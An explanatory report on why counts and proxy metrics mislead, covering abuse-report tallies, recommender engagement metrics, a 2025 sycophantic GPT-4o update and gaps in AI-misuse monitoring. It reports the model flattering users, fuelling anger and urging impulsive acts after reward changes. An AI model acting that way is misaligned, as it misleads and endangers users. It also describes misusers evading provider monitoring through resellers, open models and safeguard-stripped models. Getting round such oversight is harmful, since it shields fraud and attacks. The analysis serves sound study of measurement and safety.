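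The AI-related count included a million reports that didn't belong there, and companies also left the AI label off most of the files that needed it. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 of the images and videos they received as AI-generated, while the companies had marked just over 11,000 that way.

Pfefferkorn wants NCMEC to replace the single checkbox with more specific options. NCMEC replied that it is modernising the form, but that the data will only be as good as what companies choose to provide. Amazon's reports had included neither the file nor the digital fingerprint that produced the match. Both arguments have merit, but a short note from Amazon in early 2025 would have prevented most of the confusion.

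Amazon's false matches changed the direction of the overall trend. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a total of 21.3 million reports, up from 20.5 million the year before. Without the retracted reports, the total would have fallen slightly, to about 20.3 million.

### AI incident databases and the number of users

Growth in use can also raise a count. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) found that CyberTipline reports had grown steadily over a decade, largely because social media had gained more accounts, and concluded that talk of an "explosion" of abuse material was wrong.

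Databases of AI incidents have the same problem, and they also depend on press coverage. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examines two of them. The AI Incident Database holds 1,460 incidents, mostly news stories that volunteers submitted and editors checked. The monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) holds 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", which a language model picks out of news coverage.

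An event enters either database only if somebody notices the harm, recognises that AI was involved, and tells a journalist or another source. A shocking chatbot reply to an American teenager is likely to be recorded, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country with little English-language press probably won't be.

The OECD's monitor can also count one event several times, because it groups articles within a four-day window and may treat later coverage as a new event. It counts stories about trends as incidents too. The OECD entry *Meta's AI Moderation Rollback Leads to Surge in Online Abuse* (2026) describes the CCDH study of comments to lawmakers. The monitor logged tens of thousands of comments from 2025 as a single incident in June 2026 because newspapers wrote about the study.

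Mengesha and colleagues propose to estimate harm and exposure (the opportunities for the harm to occur) separately, then divide harm by exposure. They call a problem "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure both rise, "mitigating" if exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, "concentrating" if exposure falls while harm per exposure rises, and "receding" if both fall. When the data are too poor to tell, the analyst declares the question unclassifiable.

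Their main example covers conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. The harm is a reply that encourages the person or fails to discourage them. The databases were of little use for counting such replies. The OECD's monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only one case for 2024 and three for 2025 remained after duplicates and trend stories were removed.

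Mengesha and colleagues therefore built their estimates from other figures:

1. From user numbers and web traffic, they estimated that weekly US chatbot users grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI had reported that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this to every chatbot and every week gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
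3. From OpenAI's tests of its models, they estimated that 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
4. Multiplying month by month gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell from 60% to 33%. (The paper inverts the division, as 3/1.7, but its answer is roughly right.) This result is classed as "mitigating", which had a probability of 58.6% in a simulation of the uncertainties. A reader who saw only the number of harmful conversations would have concluded that chatbots were getting more dangerous.

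However, the harm estimate is exposure multiplied by the share of bad replies, so dividing it by exposure just gives back that share. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation is therefore OpenAI's own claim about its newer models, averaged over the year and applied to all its competitors. OpenAI also measured those shares on deliberately challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones.

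Comparing whole years also hides what happened within them. On the paper's assumptions, there were about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 (0.15% of 34 million users, times 60%) and about 29,000 a week in December 2025 (0.15% of 243 million, times 8%). The annual total rose by two-thirds, but the weekly number ended slightly lower than it began. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

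Publishing a count with a weak denominator is still better than publishing the count alone, because others can then replace the denominator with a better one. For deliberate harms, a better denominator may not exist. The method could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and most failed attempts go unreported.

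## Engagement metrics and user ratings used as targets

The CyberTipline's totals moved when companies changed what they reported, but a signal can also stop tracking harm because someone is trying to raise it. This happens constantly with recommender systems, the software that picks which post or video a user sees next. Most large platforms rank items mainly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes, comments and viewing. The company usually tracks engagement on its dashboard too, and treats a rise as evidence that people like what they get. If the software raises engagement in ways that leave people worse off, the dashboard will still appear to show an improvement.

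### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to collapse when people try to use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Neither version explains how the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways, which often occur together. Applied to a recommender, they look like this:

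| Variant | What goes wrong | Recommender example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking high scores also picks errors in the score | The videos with the highest predicted watch time include many for which the prediction was too high |
| Extremal | The score and the goal part ways at extreme values | More watching may go with more enjoyment up to an hour a day, but not at ten hours |
| Causal | Acting on the score directly breaks its link to the goal | The app plays the next video automatically, so watch time rises although nobody likes the videos more |
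| Adversarial | People with other goals exploit the score | Creators use misleading thumbnails to win clicks |

Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional form of Goodhart's law unavoidable, because any inexact measure contains some error. The damage it does depends on the size of that error.

Suppose a video's score is *S* = *V* + *ε*, where *V* is its true value to the viewer and *ε* is an independent error. Both have a normal distribution with mean zero. The expected value of a video with score *s* is then

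E[*V* | *S* = *s*] = *s* · Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*ε*))

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a video that scores 4 has an expected value of 2. Suppose some producers then learn which titles and thumbnails raise the score without improving the video, and the variance of the error triples. The fraction falls to 1 / (1 + 3), and a video that scores 4 has an expected value of 1.

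The company's dashboard improves even as viewers get less value. If the variance of *V* is 1 and the system recommends the top 1% of videos by score, increasing the error variance from 1 to 3 raises the average score of the recommended videos by 41%, from about 3.8 to 5.3, but lowers their average value by 29%, from about 1.9 to 1.3.

Even then, the recommended videos are much better than a random pick, which would have an average value of zero. With normal errors, a higher score always means a better video on average. *On Goodhart's law* shows that this can fail when the errors have a heavier tail, so that huge errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. If the errors have a power-law tail that is heavier than the tail of the true values, score and value are negatively correlated among the top scorers, so pushing for the very highest scores leads to worse recommendations.

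An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 gives a hint of this. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) cite it in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a paper based on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Facebook had asked users whether posts were good for the world and whether they were bad for the world. Posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2%, did worse than average on both questions. However, reach isn't quite the same as a ranking score, and "good for the world" is also a proxy.

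### A better heartbeat and more deaths

Medical researchers have a name for the worst case. In the surrogate paradox, as *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it, a treatment improves a proxy, the proxy goes along with the outcome that matters, and yet the treatment makes that outcome worse. ("Surrogate" is the medical word for a proxy outcome.)

The standard example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have extra beats starting in the lower chambers of the heart after a heart attack are more likely to die of heart problems. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so it seemed obvious that they would save lives. CAST randomly assigned patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed to receive either the drug or a placebo.

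According to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. A clinic that monitored only the extra beats would have thought the treatment was working well.

The link between extra beats and death was real, but it was observed in patients who weren't taking the drugs. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* gives three questions, from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, for judging in advance whether a proxy may mislead in this way. They apply just as well to an app. Say a company notices that people who frequently open its app tend to remain users, and starts sending more notifications to get people to open it more.

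A change that raises the proxy can still hurt the outcome in another way. Notifications, for example, annoy people, and some of them will delete the app. Something else might also explain why the proxy and the outcome go together. People with a lot of free time may both open the app often and stay for years, in which case extra opens achieve nothing. The change might also raise the proxy among the wrong people. Notifications may mostly bring back loyal users who would have stayed anyway, and do little for the newcomers whom an extra visit would have won over.

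Facebook has run roughly the reverse of this experiment. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Facebook sent people only the notifications most relevant to them. These users spent less time on Facebook than the control group at first, but more after a year.

### Predicting a year from a week

Companies care most about what happens over quarters and years, but Sigerson and colleagues put the usual length of an experiment at between three days and three months. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) develops one method for estimating long-term effects from short-term results, for use in job training and education as well as at technology companies.

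The method needs two sets of data. In historical records, analysts fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome *Y* from short-term measures *S* and background characteristics *X*:

*μ*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]

They then run a short experiment, calculate this prediction for everyone in it, and compare the averages for people who did and didn't get the change. If the model is linear, they can multiply the effect on each short-term measure by its coefficient and add up the results. For example, suppose that in past data each extra session in the first week was associated with 2 more active days over six months, and each extra hour with 0.5 more. A new ranking that adds 0.1 sessions and 0.4 hours would have a predicted effect of 0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 active days.

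This is right only if three assumptions hold:

- Unconfoundedness: the people who got the change were comparable to those who didn't, given their background. Random assignment takes care of this.
- Surrogacy: the change affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures. The CAST drugs violated this, since two patients with the same heartbeat had different chances of survival depending on whether they took the drug.
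- Comparability: the short-term measures predict the long-term outcome in the experiment just as they did in the historical data.

Athey and colleagues point out that the surrogacy assumption can't be tested with these two datasets, because the historical data don't record who got the change and the experiment ends before the long-term outcome arrives. They recommend building a library of proxies that have worked in long studies. When they tested their method on a job-training experiment in California, an estimate based on six quarters of data came close to the programme's measured effect over nine years.

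An engagement metric is a harder case than employment because a product team can change it directly. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described an example they called "metric gaming", in which a company finds that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, so a team starts sending notifications every seven days. Day-7 engagement and the index both rise, but the earlier relationship between day-7 and day-60 engagement no longer holds, which is both a failure of comparability and an example of Goodhart's law.

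Participants from media companies also doubted that anyone could fully separate the effect of early engagement from the effects of other factors, such as having free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such confounding leads to overestimates, and that a change could raise short-term engagement while lowering long-term retention (whether people keep using the service).

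Changes apparently don't often have opposite effects in the short and the long run. Most of the 26 experts at the workshop, who came from 15 platforms and four universities, thought this was rare. Netflix looked at 200 experiments and found that the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of them. Microsoft could not find any experiment in which a significant result had turned into a significant result in the other direction.

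The exceptions mostly involve content quality. Facebook once ranked content for a random group of users without some of its quality terms, including those that demoted clickbait and pages stuffed with ads. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

This evidence is fairly reassuring about business forecasts, although two months is not very long and companies tend to stop experiments with large effects early. It is much weaker evidence about harm, because the "long-term outcome" in these experiments is nearly always product use or revenue. The finding is therefore that engagement now predicts engagement later, and people can keep using a product for years even if it isn't good for them.

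### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

Until March 2012, YouTube recommended videos according to how many clicks they got. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared this to recommending a television programme because many people had briefly flipped past it. Viewers click before seeing the video, so a good thumbnail was enough to get a video recommended. WNYC Studios discussed the "Reply Girls", a group of creators who had gamed the recommendations. YouTube responded by ranking videos mainly by how long people watched them.

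Cristos Goodrow, who spent over a decade building the system, described the change in a 2021 post for YouTube. Views fell by 20% immediately. Goodrow thought viewers were getting more out of the site, though anyone judging it by views would have seen a serious failure.

There is little public evidence that he was right. A 2012 YouTube post reported that total watch time rose immediately and kept rising, but watch time was the new target and would have risen whether or not viewers were better off. A long-term increase in retention would be better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite Goodrow's post for such an increase, but the post mentions only the drop in views.

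Creators adapted within months. Some made shorter videos so that people would finish a larger share of them, and others made longer ones to collect more minutes. YouTube told them neither would work, because the system was optimising the length of the whole viewing session, not the figures for one video. Targeting session length is a sensible defence against both tricks, but it also rewards anything that keeps people from leaving.

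Goodrow conceded that "not all watchtime is equal" and that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos. YouTube therefore asks a sample of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never see or answer the survey, so a model predicts what they would have said. YouTube keeps some answers out of the training data to check the model's predictions against them.

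That check can show whether the model predicts star ratings correctly, but not whether the ratings measure value. Goodrow gives the example of a viewer who is very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube has human evaluators judge video quality, and their judgements can override clicks, watch time and star ratings.

In 2015 YouTube also began to demote sensational "tabloid" videos. According to Cunningham and colleagues, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a holdout group without the change. A two-week experiment would have counted against the demotion.

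### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). The company reasoned that a post that starts a conversation is worth more than one people scroll past, so it gave more weight in the ranking to predicted comments and similar responses. On its face this is a better proxy for value than time spent, since writing a comment takes some effort.

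Cunningham and colleagues summarise internal documents on how Facebook tested the change, which it did by comparing users with holdout groups and asking people how they felt. In one test, the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5% higher with MSI. Other measures, such as satisfaction with the feed and whether it showed people who mattered to the user, changed little or not at all. A survey of 100,000 people, with a six-month holdout for comparison, found no difference in general well-being.

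So a change that Facebook designed around meaningful interaction made people slightly more satisfied at best. This doesn't prove that the change did harm, and it is very hard to affect well-being by changing a feed. For instance, hiding the number of likes on Instagram reduced negative social comparison by 2% in one internal study, but again had no effect on well-being.

Comments are a flawed signal because people also comment when they are angry. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content that comes close to breaking the rules "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Several leaked Facebook analyses found that highly engaging posts about politics and health were of low quality. In 2021 Facebook stopped boosting political posts for predicted comments or shares. This change is probably the best evidence that the company no longer trusted these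 signals in politics. Two other platforms at the workshop also ranked political and health content differently.

The holdout tests could also miss changes in what publishers and politicians posted. If newspapers and politicians noticed that angry posts now reached more people and wrote more of them, people in the holdout group would see those posts too, so comparing them with other users would not reveal the effect. Cunningham and colleagues mention that many publishers report being sensitive to changes in ranking.

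### What Twitter users wanted to see

People may engage with angry posts because they want to see them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tried to find out by asking users.

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online platform that pays people to take surveys. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about each of the roughly 20 tweets, in random order. The study compared how the same person judged the two sets of tweets. It did not assign people to different feeds or test how a feed affects them over time.

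The effects below are in standard deviations (SD), and a positive number means more in the engagement-based timeline.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 | – |
| Tweet is partisan | – | +0.24 |
| Tweet is hostile to the other political side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | – | −0.17 |
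| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, an effect of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the engagement-based timeline seems angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. The effects on what people wanted are much smaller. An effect of 0.06 would mean that people prefer the engagement-based tweet about 52% of the time, and an effect of −0.18 would mean that they prefer it about 45% of the time.

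So the engagement-based ranking picked tweets that people liked slightly better overall, but for politics it did worse than showing the latest tweets. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with this ranking. A dashboard of time spent would therefore show an improvement, even though users say they don't want the political tweets the ranking picks.

What people say they want is an imperfect proxy too. Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline of the tweets people said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

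The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The simulation could draw on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them already selected by the engagement ranking. Twitter has also changed its ranking since then. The result is good evidence that engagement and stated preference can diverge, and of roughly how much they did on one platform in one month.

### The case for engagement, and the 2020 election experiments

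Engagement does carry information about value. Most people don't click on things that bore them, and Goodrow reports that viewers are on average more satisfied with videos they share or like. Several platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years. Those users spent substantially less time on the service and were less likely to keep using it, so it is unlikely that the chronological feed made all of them better off.

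Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one can increase the share of untrustworthy or abusive content that users see. In 2020, Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed during the US election campaign. Over three months, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, while the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. On Twitter, users in a holdout group with a chronological feed saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" content per view. The normal rankings use quality filters as well as engagement predictions, which probably explains much of the increase, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of ranking by engagement.

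The 2020 experiments found little effect on attitudes. Large changes to the feed typically moved broad measures such as polarisation by less than 0.05 SD, and Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on how much people disliked the other party. These effects are smaller than we would expect if engagement ranking were tearing democracies apart, and the experiments were much larger and better controlled than the Twitter audit.

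However, the experiments changed some individuals' feeds and left the rest of the platform unchanged. Politicians, newspapers and friends kept posting for an audience that still had the engagement ranking. If the ranking mainly works by changing what people write, as Milli and colleagues suggest it might, these experiments could not have detected that effect. They also lasted three months and studied people who had used ranked feeds for years, during an election campaign when many had presumably made up their minds. An average can also hide a concentrated effect, since a 1% change overall might be a 10% change for a tenth of users.

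In *Ranking for Engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) model the feedback loop between ranking and behaviour that such experiments leave out, and argue that it contributes to misinformation and polarisation. Their model is theoretical, so it can show that this effect is possible but not how large it is on any actual platform.

In a newer, more practical experiment, a team at Northwestern University (2026) compared an imitation of engagement ranking, a chronological feed, and a feed that demoted toxic posts and people who post constantly. Over two months and some 20 million posts, the third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. If that holds up on real platforms, companies may lose less than they fear if they stop ranking purely for engagement.

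### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users can give a response a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and OpenAI uses these ratings in training. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

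OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it separately.

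In the earlier model's terms, a rating is the value of the answer plus an error, and part of that error comes from how pleasant it is to be agreed with. Training reinforces whatever raises the rating, so it can produce a system that agrees with users even if no producer has worked out that agreement raises ratings.

Before the release, automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, were generally positive, and the small number of users who got the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. Its managers gave the evaluations and the A/B test more weight than the impressions of a few testers, and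 released the model.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its metrics for such tests, alongside usage and side-by-side preferences. If a company trains a model to get more thumbs-up and then tests whether it does, a good result mostly confirms that the training worked. An AI labeller that makes the same errors as the system that removes content has much the same weakness. The testers' impressions were vague but didn't depend on the ratings.

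The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that users soon complained that the model had become obsequious. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The episode lasted less than a week, which is quick compared with Google Flu Trends. But flattery this heavy is easy to spot, and people post screenshots of it. A model that was only slightly too agreeable might have stayed in use for months.

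OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release on their own, even if the A/B tests looked good.
- Hands-on testing would count for more, and some updates would first go to volunteers.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

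The second promise matters most because it lets a person's judgement overrule a metric. It is also the hardest to keep, because someone has to delay a product that users appear to love.

In its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. This should help with flattery that people get tired of. It would help less with someone who enjoys having a chatbot confirm his suspicions about his neighbours and is still satisfied a year later. OpenAI also can't wait a year before each release, so it would have to predict long-term satisfaction from the first days or weeks of use, which requires the same assumptions as the surrogate index.

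## Monitoring the misuse of AI systems

Someone who uses a chatbot to write scam emails has a reason to hide it, whereas ChatGPT's users had no reason to hide which answers they liked. If the company bans him, he can open another account or switch to a model that nobody monitors. The figures AI companies publish on the misuse they catch therefore depend heavily on where the misusers have gone.

### From a suspicious message to a threat report

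Providers, the companies that run AI models and sell access to them, monitor misuse in broadly similar ways. They start with a classifier that scores each message and may block an answer or just record the score. Engineers build the classifier to recognise particular kinds of misuse, so someone has to think of each kind beforehand. But according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

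A single message rarely shows whether someone is misusing the system. A request to make an email about an unpaid bill sound more urgent is ordinary office work, but 3,000 such requests in one night, each for an email to a different pensioner, suggest fraud. The provider therefore adds up the message scores for each account and looks for groups of accounts that seem to share an owner.

A provider can also look for misuse that nobody has built a classifier for, without having staff read everyone's conversations. In 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio that does this. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details, and software groups similar summaries together. Analysts see only groups that include enough different users. Hundreds of accounts writing near-identical product reviews will stand out. The minimum group size protects privacy, but it also hides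 misuse by someone working alone.

Human investigators then read the conversations of the most worrying accounts and follow up on tips from the police and other companies. They may ban the accounts, warn the victims, and describe the case in a public threat report.

Each step from detection to public reporting leaves out some misuse. Out of 10,000 abusive accounts, the classifier might flag 4,000, investigators might have time for 500, and the threat report might describe ten. Those ten will probably belong to spies and extortionists rather than people mass-producing fake reviews, so threat reports are a poor guide to what misuse usually looks like.

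### What moves the published numbers

Three kinds of figures come out of this process, and all of them can move while misuse stays the same:

| Published number | Can rise because | Can fall because |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | The provider bans faster, tightens its rules or gains users | Identity checks make new accounts harder to open, or many misusers share one account |
| Cases disrupted | The provider hires investigators or gets more tips | Investigators spend months on one big case, or merge several cases into one |
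| Share of conversations flagged | Engineers lower the classifier's threshold, or a news story makes people curious about a dangerous topic | Harmless use grows, or the classifier gets worse |

Bans are especially hard to interpret. Suppose a spammer always wants ten working accounts and replaces each one as soon as he loses it. If the provider takes 30 days to ban an account, it bans ten of his accounts a month. If it takes one day, it bans 300. The spammer is worse off, if anything, but anyone who measures misuse by the number of bans will think that spam has increased thirtyfold.

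The number of reported cases depends mostly on how much work the investigators can do. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since its threat reports began in February 2024. That is about two a month, a rate that probably reflects the size of OpenAI's team more than the number of networks. The company also decides what counts as a case, so a gang that runs five different scams could be one case or five.

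Dividing the number of flagged conversations by the total number of conversations corrects for growth in usage. But the resulting share can fall just because harmless use grows, which can also happen with Meta's prevalence figure. The share can also fall while misuse is growing if the classifier starts to miss more of it.

### What a provider cannot see

Some misuse can't be investigated afterward because the provider has no record of the conversation. Business customers often insist that a provider not store their data. As of 2025, OpenAI normally kept logs from its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. A classifier can still score messages as they pass through the system. But if a victim complains three months later, investigators can't read the conversation,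 and engineers who build a better classifier can't run it on the old traffic.

Other misuse is mixed with other users' traffic. A reseller who buys access and secretly sells it on looks like one customer with unusually varied interests. Adding up scores by account works badly in this case, because the account may have hundreds of users, only a few of whom run scams. If the provider bans the account, all of its users lose access, but the ban count rises by only one.

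Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where the developer gets no logs and can't monitor its use. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that these models were approaching the hacking abilities of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which gave attackers more options outside monitored services. Underground markets were also selling models with their safeguards disabled.

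Skilled attackers can probably leave a monitored AI system more easily than other misusers can. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes this point in its commentary on Anthropic's findings, *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, the firm notes, so its data probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing. If so, the misusers a provider can still see will become less and less typical, and the provider could come to believe that it is dealing mainly with amateurs.

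A small invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose criminals run 1,000 AI-assisted scam operations in one quarter and 1,500 in the next. The provider catches half of the operations that use its model directly, a tenth of those that use it through resellers, and none of those on downloaded models:

| How the scammers get their AI | Operations, first quarter | Caught | Operations, second quarter | Caught |
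|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with the provider | 700 | 350 | 400 | 200 |
| Resold access to the provider's model | 100 | 10 | 300 | 30 |
| Downloaded models | 200 | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 360 | 1,500 | 230 |

Scam operations rise by 50%, while the number the provider catches falls by 36%, even though its monitoring works equally well in every row. The provider could truthfully report that it had found far fewer scammers. Pooling all providers' counts would correct for scammers who switch companies, but not for the 800 operations that use downloaded models.

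### Attacks and breaches in late 2026

In autumn 2026, government agencies published evidence from the victims' side. The British and American warnings are fairly convincing about AI's involvement but give no totals. Japan's breach totals don't show how many involved AI.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) on 24 November. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC linked the rise to the spread of software that lets AI agents carry out attacks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Providers see least of what happens on open models and through illegal resellers, so the big companies' ban counts could have been flat or falling that autumn even if attacks were rising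 as the NCSC said.

The NCSC's evidence that attackers used AI seems solid, since organisations in several sectors had reported such incidents and the agency could name the software. The size of the rise is unknown, because the agency called it only "marked", which could mean 30% or tenfold. The agency also said the attackers were not exploiting any new kind of weakness.

The NCSC considers current AI attack software noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warns that future versions may be stealthier. If so, the number of attacks that investigators recognise as AI-assisted could fall while the real number keeps rising.

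Three weeks before the NCSC's post, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI was helping companies find and fix huge numbers of software flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This is hard to reconcile with a rise in attacks that began in September. The two statements may concern different things, since the NCSC's post was about familiar weaknesses rather than newly discovered flaws. The agency may also not have recognised the rise until late November, two months after it began.

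*Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government and Private Sector* (2026), issued by the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) on 5 December, warned of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's official term for AI.) *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the country's cybersecurity agency also said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

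The FBI bases its description on investigations and reports from victims. It recognises the use of AI partly by the speed of an attack and partly by traces that a particular tool leaves, but it notes that attackers may alter those traces. It therefore has better evidence about careless attackers than about careful ones.

According to an FBI alert from November, which Hays Post reprinted in *FBI warning* (2026), attackers using one open-source framework had taken personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Researchers had also found more than 1,600 of the framework's control panels on the public internet by early November. This count is a weak basis for estimating the number of attackers because the FBI expects many more copies behind firewalls, and some of the visible ones may belong to security teams testing their own systems. The developer removed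 the original from the internet in October, but copies and a commercial version kept spreading.

AI is easily blamed for too much when outages coincide with warnings about AI attacks. In November, a series of outages hit Microsoft and several US agencies as such warnings were appearing, but Skinner reports that officials attributed most of them to technical problems.

Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, summarises recent data leaks through unauthorised access in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026). It received 166 reports in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, so the daily rate rose from about 10 in September to 52 in October. It received 1,256 reports in the entire previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

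Some of the jump may come from how the commission counts reports. If a company has hired a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same leak, so one break-in at a contractor with 50 clients could produce 51 reports. Companies must also report possible leaks, and publicity about the first cases could have led others to check their systems. The commission counts reports by the month they arrived, so some of October's may concern earlier break-ins.

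But reports of large leaks rose just as fast. The commission received 17 reports of leaks affecting more than 100,000 people in September and 45 in the first 16 days of October, about five times as many per day, so an increase in trivial reports can't explain the rise. Double reporting could still inflate both figures, but it would have to have become several times more common within weeks to explain the rise, so most of it is probably real.

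The commission's summary doesn't mention AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. 日本時事新聞 reported in *攻撃にAI使用の可能性高い* (2026) that Japan's National Cybersecurity Office thought it highly likely that attackers were using AI to research targets and break in. That judgement is reasonable, given what British and American agencies were seeing at the same time. But neither account gives the share of the 830 reports in which investigators found evidence of AI.

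### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

Providers use similar tools to look for users who may harm themselves. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* puts the first group at about 560,000 people, based on 800 million weekly users. The second group would be 1.2 million.

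These figures count signs in text, so they might include a novelist writing a delusional character and will miss someone who is seriously ill but asks only about spreadsheets. The definitions also vary. For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages (0.05%) also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The categories overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

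The figures also don't measure harm that ChatGPT has caused. Some of its users would be in crisis even if chatbots didn't exist, and OpenAI points out that mental distress is present in every society.

OpenAI didn't publish the detector's precision or sensitivity with the estimates, and at rates this low, small errors can greatly change the result. A detector that wrongly flagged seven in 10,000 users would produce the 0.07% figure even if there were no real cases.

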